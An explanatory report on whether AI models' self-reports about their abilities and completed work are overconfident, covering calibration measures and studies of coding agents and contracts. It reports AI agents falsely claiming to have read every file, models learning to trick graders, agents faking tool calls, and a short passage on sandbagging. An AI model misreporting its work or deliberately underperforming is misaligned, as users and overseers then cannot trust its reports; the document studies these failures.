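# Whether AI systems can correct overconfident self-reports by examining themselves

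## What is an AI system's self-report, and how can it be overconfident?

A self-report is a statement an AI model makes about its own abilities, completed work, values or internal states. Users of chatbots and coding assistants often see such statements. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant whether it can fix a bug, and it replies that it can. An hour later, it reports that the fix works and that it has checked every affected file. The programmer uses the first reply to decide whether to hand over the task, and the second to decide whether to check the result.

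Many self-reports are too favourable. Overclaiming means any self-report more favourable than the evidence supports, whatever the cause and whether or not it was intended. Leaving intent out lets researchers count errors without first settling what a model "meant". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a file reader or a web browser to carry out tasks of many steps. It counts an agent's final message as an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it. Overclaiming therefore differs from two better-known faults: hallucination, which researchers judge against the user's input or facts about the world, and sycophancy, which is agreement with a view that the user has voiced. An agent can falsely report having read a file without any prompting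 from the user, and the evidence against that report is in the agent's own log.

### How a language model comes to describe itself

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a web of connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of each connection so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document. Its training text includes science fiction about robots and news stories about chatbots, but very little of it can describe the model itself, which did not exist when people wrote the text.

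Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who can write many characters. On their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and a self-report is something this character would plausibly say. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Text about an AI can therefore shape how a model behaves when it plays that AI. The account fits some false self-reports well because they would suit a human character. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver goods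 in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

Human writing may also pass on human overconfidence, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, propose. But they also found that people about as accurate as the more advanced models were far less overconfident. Plain imitation of human judgment would not produce that difference, so something else must add to it. (One possibility is that people sound surer in print than they are when an experimenter asks them for a number.)

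Post-training follows pre-training and turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, such as sample answers to users' requests. If the sample answers describe an assistant's abilities confidently, the model learns to write that way about abilities it may not have. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences ("reinforcement learning from human feedback") or from automatic checks of, for example, mathematical answers and computer code ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"). Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. If the grader sees only the final message, a convincing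 statement that the work is complete can score as high as complete work.

The system prompt also influences a model's self-reports once the model is in use. It is text that the developer places before the conversation, often including the model's name and a list of its tools. Developers can use it to correct simple errors, such as an offer to search the web from a model with no web access. However, the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on that model's safety tests, observes that system prompts are easy to change but affect outputs less than post-training does.

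### Ability, work done, and conduct

Most of the self-reports that users rely on concern one of three things, and the evidence for checking them differs.

"I can fix this bug" is a claim about ability, a prediction that only an attempt can test. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, test such claims by asking a model for its probability of success on a programming task and, separately, having it try the task. A probability given before the attempt is in-advance confidence. After-the-fact confidence is given once the model has produced an answer, so it can draw on more information because the model can reread that answer.

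When an agent says "I read every file," it is making a claim about work it has already done, and its log lists which files it opened. If the claim is wrong, the mistake is a strange one, because the agent didn't have to predict anything and, in principle, only had to check its log.

"I would not give in to pressure" is a claim about values or conduct that covers many situations, most of which have never arisen. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests one version of it by asking a model how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, then pushing back on its correct answers and counting how often it abandons them.

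### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists studied overconfidence in people long before anyone could ask a language model how sure it was, and they used the word for different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the usage into three kinds:

- Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own ability, performance or chance of success. A student who believes she got five of ten quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated her score.
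- Overplacement is too high an opinion of one's standing relative to others. A student who thinks his score was the best in the class, when half the class beat him, has overplaced himself.
- Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right number, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

These do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores while believing that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain the pattern without any appeal to vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough feeling for how it went, and sensibly mixes that feeling with what she expected beforehand:

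estimated score = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × felt score

where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the feeling becomes less reliable. For other people's scores she has even less to go on, so *w* is larger. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she expected 5 out of 10, that *w* is one third for herself and two thirds for others, and that her feeling happens to be accurate. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 2, she puts herself at 3 and the others at 4. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, she puts herself at 7 and the others at 6. She overestimates and underplaces herself on the hard quiz, and does the opposite on the easy one, although she has reasoned correctly from what she knew.

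Language models show part of this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence came from hard questions, such as logic problems from a law-school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. Stated confidence that changes too little with difficulty would explain this underconfidence, but a general tendency of models to overrate themselves would not.

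Most studies of models ask for a probability on each question and compare it with the result, which is also the most common method in research on humans. Moore and Healy point out that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. If someone is 95% sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone, but people who are that sure are right only 80% of the time, the gap measures both how much they overestimate their performance and how much too certain they are of a fact. Barkan and colleagues average the stated probabilities over many tasks and subtract the true success rate, which gives overestimation of overall performance, but they still collect only one probability per task. Fuller measures of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success, use the same kind of data.

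Overplacement has had little attention. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models answer questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compared the overconfidence of these roles with that of the model answering as itself. This is a clever substitute for comparing a model with others, but the same model plays every role. A more direct comparison is under way in a study by Moore, which the Social Science Prediction Platform lists as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (2026). People and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own performance and that of others, which yields all three measures. The platform took forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026.

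### Three sources of a false self-report

The same false sentence can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a model's self-report is overconfident because the model lacks information about its own performance. A new model has no record of its success rates, and its training text describes other systems. Reinforcement learning does depend on the model's own successes and failures, but it works by adjusting connection strengths, which does not in itself give the model a record it can read. The natural remedy is to give the model evidence, such as test results, a history of past attempts or the log of the task. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with claims about conduct and found that showing a model its own measured behaviour in other situations made its predictions somewhat better, though still weak. Training such a model to be more honest would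 at most teach it to hedge, because it has no better information to report.

In other cases the model has the information it needs, but its answer is biased in its own favour. To distinguish this bias from ignorance, Blandfort and Pawar held the information fixed and changed only the subject of the question, from "you" to "capable AI agents in general". Models gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, which is close to overplacement. More data would not remove this bias, but a different question can get around it. Asking about AI agents in general removed most of the understatement. Where models had denied that they would ever do something, asking which of two situations would produce the behaviour more often recovered some signal. However, an answer about AI in general may not apply to the model itself.

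Training may also have rewarded overconfident claims themselves. OpenAI writes that models can learn in reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts score well. It reports that o3 would sometimes claim to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not. If a model already has the correct information but is rewarded for a false statement, the reward has to change. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI set up tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with broken tools or missing inputs, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, 11% of the model's responses misrepresented its reasoning or actions, compared with 61% of o3's. The drop is large, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the test closely resembles the training.

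The causes of an overconfident self-report can act together, and telling them apart takes an experiment. If a model wrongly says "I read every file" when the log is at hand, missing information is an unlikely cause and reward is a plausible one, though a model trying to report accurately could also make this mistake if the log is very long. An overconfident "I can fix this bug" looks more like ignorance, unless the model keeps saying it after being shown its record of failures.

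### A precedent in human psychology

Doubts about self-report are much older than AI. In the best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and say why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using plausible theories about what generally causes what, rather than by observing the causes at work. Their strongest evidence came from comparing self-reports with outsiders' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women judged a job applicant from a file and then reported how much each of several details had swayed them, while observers who never saw the file guessed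 how such details would sway a person. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations of .77 to .99 (1 is perfect). Both groups were right about what influenced judgments of intelligence, where common theories happen to be correct, but badly wrong about what influenced how much the women liked the applicant. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could *never* report such processes accurately. A recent philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stockings study tests knowledge of a decision's causes and leaves open whether people can observe the deciding itself. Even so, the comparison with outsiders is useful for studying AI. A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outsider with the same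 behavioural evidence lacks. A correct self-report is not enough to show such access, because the model could have produced the same answer from a good general theory of AI assistants.

### Forms of self-examination

Self-examination is any procedure in which a model uses its own resources to check a self-report. In the simplest, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model rereads and revises its answer without outside feedback. Rereading adds no new facts, so it can help only where the model already has what it needs to spot the error. A model can also attempt sample tasks and adjust its confidence to the results, or review the log of its work before reporting on it. Developers can train it to state probabilities that match its success rate, or to admit its failings when asked. The most ambitious proposal is that a model might read and report its own internal states, the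 patterns of activity inside the network. An external check relies on evidence that does not come from the model making the claim, such as test results, tool records or measured behaviour. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because an agent can start an external check itself by running a program's tests and reading the output, even though the evidence comes from the tests.

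## How is the gap between stated and actual competence measured?

Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing how confident a model was about each task with whether it succeeded. Both are harder to establish than they sound. In the formulas below, *c* is the confidence on a task (from 0 to 1), *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *N* is the number of tasks.

### Four measures

Signed overconfidence is the simplest. It is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate:

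overconfidence = (sum of *c*) / *N* − (sum of *y*) / *N*

A positive value means that the model expected more successes than it had. A value near zero can be misleading, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a small model to choose between solving a maths problem itself and delegating it to a stronger system. The model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%, so on average it was barely overconfident. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, slightly fewer than the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every problem.

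Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at each level of confidence separately. Researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the success rate there. They then average the gaps, ignoring their sign and giving more weight to bins with more tasks:

ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin / *N*) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

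ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also does not measure discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall success rate as its confidence has an ECE of zero. High accuracy can also keep ECE low when a model is overconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.05.

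The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (sum of (*c* − *y*)²) / *N*

Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. To see why, suppose that the true chance of success is *p*. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

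The last term does not depend on the stated confidence, and the one before it is smallest when *c* equals *p*, which also makes the score attractive as a training reward. The score's weakness as a measure is that it combines calibration, discrimination and the unpredictability of the tasks in one number. A model given tasks that are close to coin-flips will score worse than one given easy tasks, even if both state exactly the right probabilities.

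AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. To calculate it, pair every solved task with every failed one:

AUROC = (pairs where the solved task has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

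An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, so halving all of them would leave the AUROC unchanged. The measure therefore cannot show whether a model is overconfident. A high AUROC also doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a model could achieve it by stating lower confidence on tasks that are hard for any AI system.

### The same ten tasks, three models

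Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and solve six. Model A states 90% confidence on every task, and Model B states 60%. Model C states 90% on the six tasks it solves and 20% on the four it fails.

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model C | +0.02 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 1 |

Model C has 90% confidence on six tasks and succeeds at all of them, and 20% confidence on the other four and fails them all. These two bins give it an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Model B's ECE is zero, so someone choosing by ECE would pick B.

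That would be a mistake, as becomes clear when somebody has to act on the numbers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering raises the expected score if *c* − (1 − *c*)λ is above zero, which means the confidence *c* must exceed λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the threshold is 67%. Model A attempts every task and scores 6 − 8 = −2 points. Model B attempts none and scores 0. Model C attempts only the six tasks it can do and scores 6.

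C's miscalibration does harm only when the penalty for a wrong answer is very large or very small. If the penalty is more than 9 points, the threshold rises above 90% and C declines tasks that it would have solved. If it is less than a quarter of a point, the threshold falls below 20% and C also attempts the four tasks that it fails. Both problems are easy to fix, because anyone with a record of C's results can learn to read its "90%" as near-certain success and its "20%" as near-certain failure. The same correction can't help B, because B gives every task the same number.

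Real models can resemble Model B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it stayed close to the average success rate, and in nine of ten groups of questions it never rose above 50%. Agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, as measured by resolution, a standard component of the Brier score, and had the better Brier score overall (0.147 against 0.171). The models were small and from one family, so the numbers may not hold for larger ones, but ECE would be misleading in the same way wherever confidence clusters around the average success rate.

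Benchmarks can build this problem into their scores. *AwarenessBench*, a test of 18 models by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), scores how well a model evaluates its own answers as 1 minus the model's ECE. Under that rule, B would get full marks and C would get 0.86.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bins. Suppose they split Model B's ten tasks into two bins of five, and four of the six successes happen to land in the first. The success rates are now 80% and 40%, each 20 points away from the stated 60%, so B's error rises from 0 to 0.20 even though B has not changed. Putting all of C's tasks into a single bin cuts its error from 0.14 to 0.02.

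A sample of only ten tasks exaggerates how much ECE depends on binning, but the problem persists in larger tests, partly because models tend to report a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's confidence on a broad multiple-choice exam bunched at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a larger shift between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of items. Switching from the first to the second raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The ECE of Jev, a specialised model whose confidence varies more smoothly, barely changed (0.157 to 0.154), so Sonnet 5's large advantage over it disappeared.

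Some binning methods leave less to the researcher's choice. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts one that uses as many bins as possible while the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. Kim and Kang tried four ways of estimating calibration error and found that the choice mattered much less than the prompt under which they measured confidence. Binning therefore matters mostly when two models have similar scores. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE, as Kim and Kang recommend, does more to prevent a wrong conclusion than changing the binning method.

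### Where the confidence number comes from

The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the reply reflects both whether the model has information about its own uncertainty and whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. The stated confidence can also depend on the wrong features of an answer. When Kim and Kang supplied ready-made answers for models to rate, a correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. On a set of trivia questions, switching between two correct forms of the same answer changed confidence by 11.4 points.

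A second source of confidence estimates is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 1 and take the highest as the model's confidence, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). For longer answers, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score low merely for being long. Many companies do not release these probabilities for their commercial models. Even when they are available, a low value may reflect unusual wording rather than a doubtful fact.

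Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence had the higher AUROC. A claim that one of them is "better calibrated" therefore means little without the exact prompt.

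Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten attempts give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) samples complete runs, each with its own chain of thought. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. For agents, the computation grows further with the length of the task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes, because researchers may have to repeat the whole task. A more basic limit is that a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

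Finally, researchers can infer confidence from a model's decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of work contracts that paid $1 for a successful program and cost $1 for a failed one. A model that maximizes expected profit should accept whenever it puts its chance of success above 50%. A single decision shows only whether the model's estimate is above or below 50%, so researchers must vary the stakes to measure it more precisely. Decisions also depend on the model's attitude to risk. Barkan and colleagues found that many large models were risk-averse, so a model may refuse a contract even when it expects to succeed.

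### When the signals disagree

These methods often give different results, which suggests that they do not all measure one underlying quantity. Ghosh and colleagues measured the same models' confidence using a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions with those ratings when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. At those stakes, answering is the better choice above 67% confidence, so a model that really was 90% sure should never have passed.

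Wang and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which models kept answering when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. The models almost never declined to answer, even as the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but with a penalty of 10 points, answering is justified only at 91% or above. Software that applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence would have raised its average score at high penalties, adjusted for penalty size, from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model did not use when deciding whether to answer.

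This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' decisions about contracts were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but the two experiments tested different things. Barkan and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and looked at whether models accepted the contracts they were more confident about. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty and looked at whether models became more cautious, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second. The setting may matter too, since a model that has learned to answer questions may treat an exam differently from a business offer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also gives evidence that confidence influences decisions to abstain, so the failure Wang and colleagues found does not mean that confidence has no effect on behavior.

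Stated confidence may match a model's decisions without matching the facts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show each answer to a fictitious user or withhold it. The models did not know about the second stage when they gave their ratings. Across four models that answered without a chain of thought, ratings on a verbal scale separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The ratings were usually much better at predicting the later decision. Kumaran found a similar pattern in reasoning models and concludes that stated confidence is closer to a readiness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of its correctness. Barkan and colleagues had taken the match between confidence and decisions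 as evidence that stated confidence is reliable. If Kumaran is right, that evidence is weak, because confidence and decisions could both come from the same readiness to commit.

### What counts as being able to do a task

The record of successes also depends on the researchers' choices. A language model's output usually varies from one attempt to the next, so whether it counts as able to solve a problem often depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must be correct. Yang and colleagues gave models five attempts at each problem. For open-ended maths, they counted a model as able if at least one attempt was correct. For multiple-choice science, where a lucky guess is easier, they required at least three.

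The measured gap can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are scored. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.3 and *K* = 5, that is 83%, while the chance of three or more successes is only 16%. A model that states 80% confidence is then underconfident by 3 points if one correct attempt is enough, overconfident by 50 points if it gets a single attempt, and overconfident by 64 points if a majority of attempts must be correct. If the question doesn't specify the rule, the model's answer may assume a different one from the researcher's, so some measured overconfidence could come from a misunderstanding of the question.

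The measured gap also depends on how answers are graded. When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting any answer that contained the expected text, measured accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average. The models' answers and stated confidence stayed the same, so their measured overconfidence rose by the same amount. Automatic graders can also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 grades by hand and found five errors, all correct maths answers that the software had marked wrong because of formatting.

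Researchers testing reasoning models must also decide how much thinking to allow. When a study asks for confidence in advance, a model might solve the whole problem in its hidden chain of thought before reporting its "prediction". Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their tests on short programming tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero, but this meant measuring the models without an ability that people would normally use. Li and colleagues instead set reasoning effort to medium where a model allowed it. For agents, the available tools and the number of steps also matter. Barkan and colleagues allowed 70 tool calls on longer programming tasks, enough that the limit rarely mattered, but an agent limited to ten might fail at many of the same tasks. A measured gap between confidence and competence therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and comparisons between models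 are fair only if those conditions match.

### Checking claims about completed work

Claims about finished work must be measured differently, because a claim like "I read every file" includes no probability. Smyth and colleagues check such claims against the agent's log, which contains every command the agent issues and everything it gets back. In their test, OverclaimBench, agents review collections of files.

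The comparison requires a definition of reading. Smyth and colleagues identify every line that appears in only one file of the collection. They count a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of any tool, including tools used by agents to which the main agent delegated work. Listing the file's name does not count. The standard is deliberately generous, so that an agent that searches files selectively is not blamed for skipping them. If the agent claims to have read a file in full but none of its unique lines appeared, the claim is false by any reasonable standard.

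Software can do this counting without judgment, but deciding what the agent claimed requires judgment, so Smyth and colleagues use another language model for that step. The model receives the final report and the list of touched and untouched files, then classifies the report by whether the agent falsely claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or did not mention it. The model can make errors, but it does not have to work out what the agent did, because the log records that.

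The log records what text reached the agent, but not whether the agent used it. The generous definition also lets shallow work pass. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the unique lines, so the true rate of exaggeration may be higher than the measured rate. A log is also trustworthy only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of an incident in which agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

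Even with a perfect log, the result depends on which runs researchers count. An agent that has read everything can truthfully claim a complete review, so an agent that usually finishes can have a low overall rate of false claims even if it often makes them when it doesn't finish. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of all its runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%, which makes Fable 5 look more honest. But among only the runs that left files untouched, Fable 5 had the higher rate, at 74% compared with 64% for Sonnet 5. Although the overall rate shows how often to expect a false claim, the rate among incomplete runs is a better measure of whether an agent admits that it has not finished.

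## Can models predict what they will succeed at, and do they learn from failure?

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on how confident models are, before attempting a task, that they will succeed. The first used single programming tasks, the second a series of paid contracts, and the third repairs to real software.

### Predicting success on a single task

The first experiment used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a set of short Python problems. For each problem, a model gave only a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the program in a separate conversation.

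Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted it would solve more tasks than it did. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Only the Claude family showed the trend Barkan and colleagues had expected, with newer and more capable models doing better. Its overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and its ability to distinguish the two kinds of task appeared to improve, although most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The fall in overconfidence doesn't by itself show that the models became better at predicting their success, because a model that solves more tasks becomes less overconfident even if its predictions stay the same. The apparent improvement in distinguishing tasks is harder to explain this way.

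Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers to compare the models with. They cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better, with AUROCs similar to those on the coding tasks.

How well a model discriminates also depends on the kind of question. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tested this by letting models delegate questions instead of asking them for percentages. Eight of eleven models beat chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. This is surprising because people usually find it easier to tell whether they know a fact than whether they could reason their way to an answer.

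### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment gave models a chance to learn from costly failures. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with $1 to win or lose. All earlier offers, decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation, so by the last offer a model could review up to eight results. It was urged to do so and told to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

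Barkan and colleagues built the series so that guessing would earn nothing. They took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and formed every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. There are 2⁹, or 512, such orders, and each became one trial. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so Barkan and colleagues swapped out the tasks that did not fit them.) Half the tasks at each position are solvable, so the average profit per contract, in dollars, is

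profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, declines every contract, or accepts at random. A model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon began declining more offers. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of them, which is the right share, and its profits rose. Yet its AUROC did not improve, and its average stated chance of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same series, so its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also came to earn much more with only slight gains in AUROC, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

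Models could earn more without discriminating better because they already had useful information that they were not acting on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model states a 95% chance of success on seven of every ten solvable tasks and 85% on the other three, and that the proportions are reversed for unsolvable tasks. Its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts every contract it rates above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If a few failures lead it to raise its cut-off to 95% while its stated percentages stay the same, it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 20 cents per contract. Declining offers at random would have earned nothing, so the profits also confirm that the models had some ability to discriminate.

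The stated probabilities improved less than the decisions. At the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%, although it could do only half the tasks. Even eight results are enough to reveal a large error. If a model had a 90% chance on each task, it would fail four or more out of eight about once in 200 series. A model can learn more from such results about how often it fails than about which tasks it fails, which may be why AUROC improved only somewhat for most models. It got worse for several smaller ones.

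The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. The experiment used only tasks that all the original models could solve or that none of them could, so a model could do well with a general sense of what is hard for AI, without knowing its own particular strengths. It left out the other 676 tasks, which some models solved and others failed, and where that knowledge would have mattered.

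### Consistent decisions, inflated estimates

A model can lose money by misjudging its chances of success or by making bad decisions given its estimates. To distinguish the two, Barkan and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own estimates. They grouped the offers by the model's profit so far, *w*, and found the cut-off in estimated chance of success, *p*, that best separated the offers it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

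They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars. Suppose the cut-off is 70%, not the profit-maximizing 50%, when the model has made nothing yet, and set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1. Then *u*(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the models did poorly because those probabilities were too high.

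The consistent cut-offs carry most of the weight in this argument. Barkan and colleagues also report that *u* rises with profit for every model, as it should for a rational agent, but their equation guarantees this whenever the cut-off lies between 0 and 100%. It can be rewritten as

*p* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

so if one extra dollar has positive value, every extra dollar does. The consistency itself may partly come from the format of the replies. The models wrote the percentage and the decision on a single line, percentage first, and a model that has just written "90%" is likely to continue with "YES". This adds to the doubts that Kumaran's experiments raised about what such consistency proves.

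Models that seemed risk-averse may instead have learned to discount their own percentages, which would also explain why acceptance rates fell much more than stated confidence did. Either way, the harm began with the estimates. But most models were less risk-averse once they had lost more than two dollars, when they had the most failures to learn from, which counts against the discounting explanation.

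Overestimating its own ability can also limit what a misaligned model can do. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, believes it can solve 90, and wants to score 30. It would try to answer 30 of the 90 questions it thinks it can solve, and get only about 20 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their target scores by enough that evaluators would probably notice.

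### Confidence during a long task

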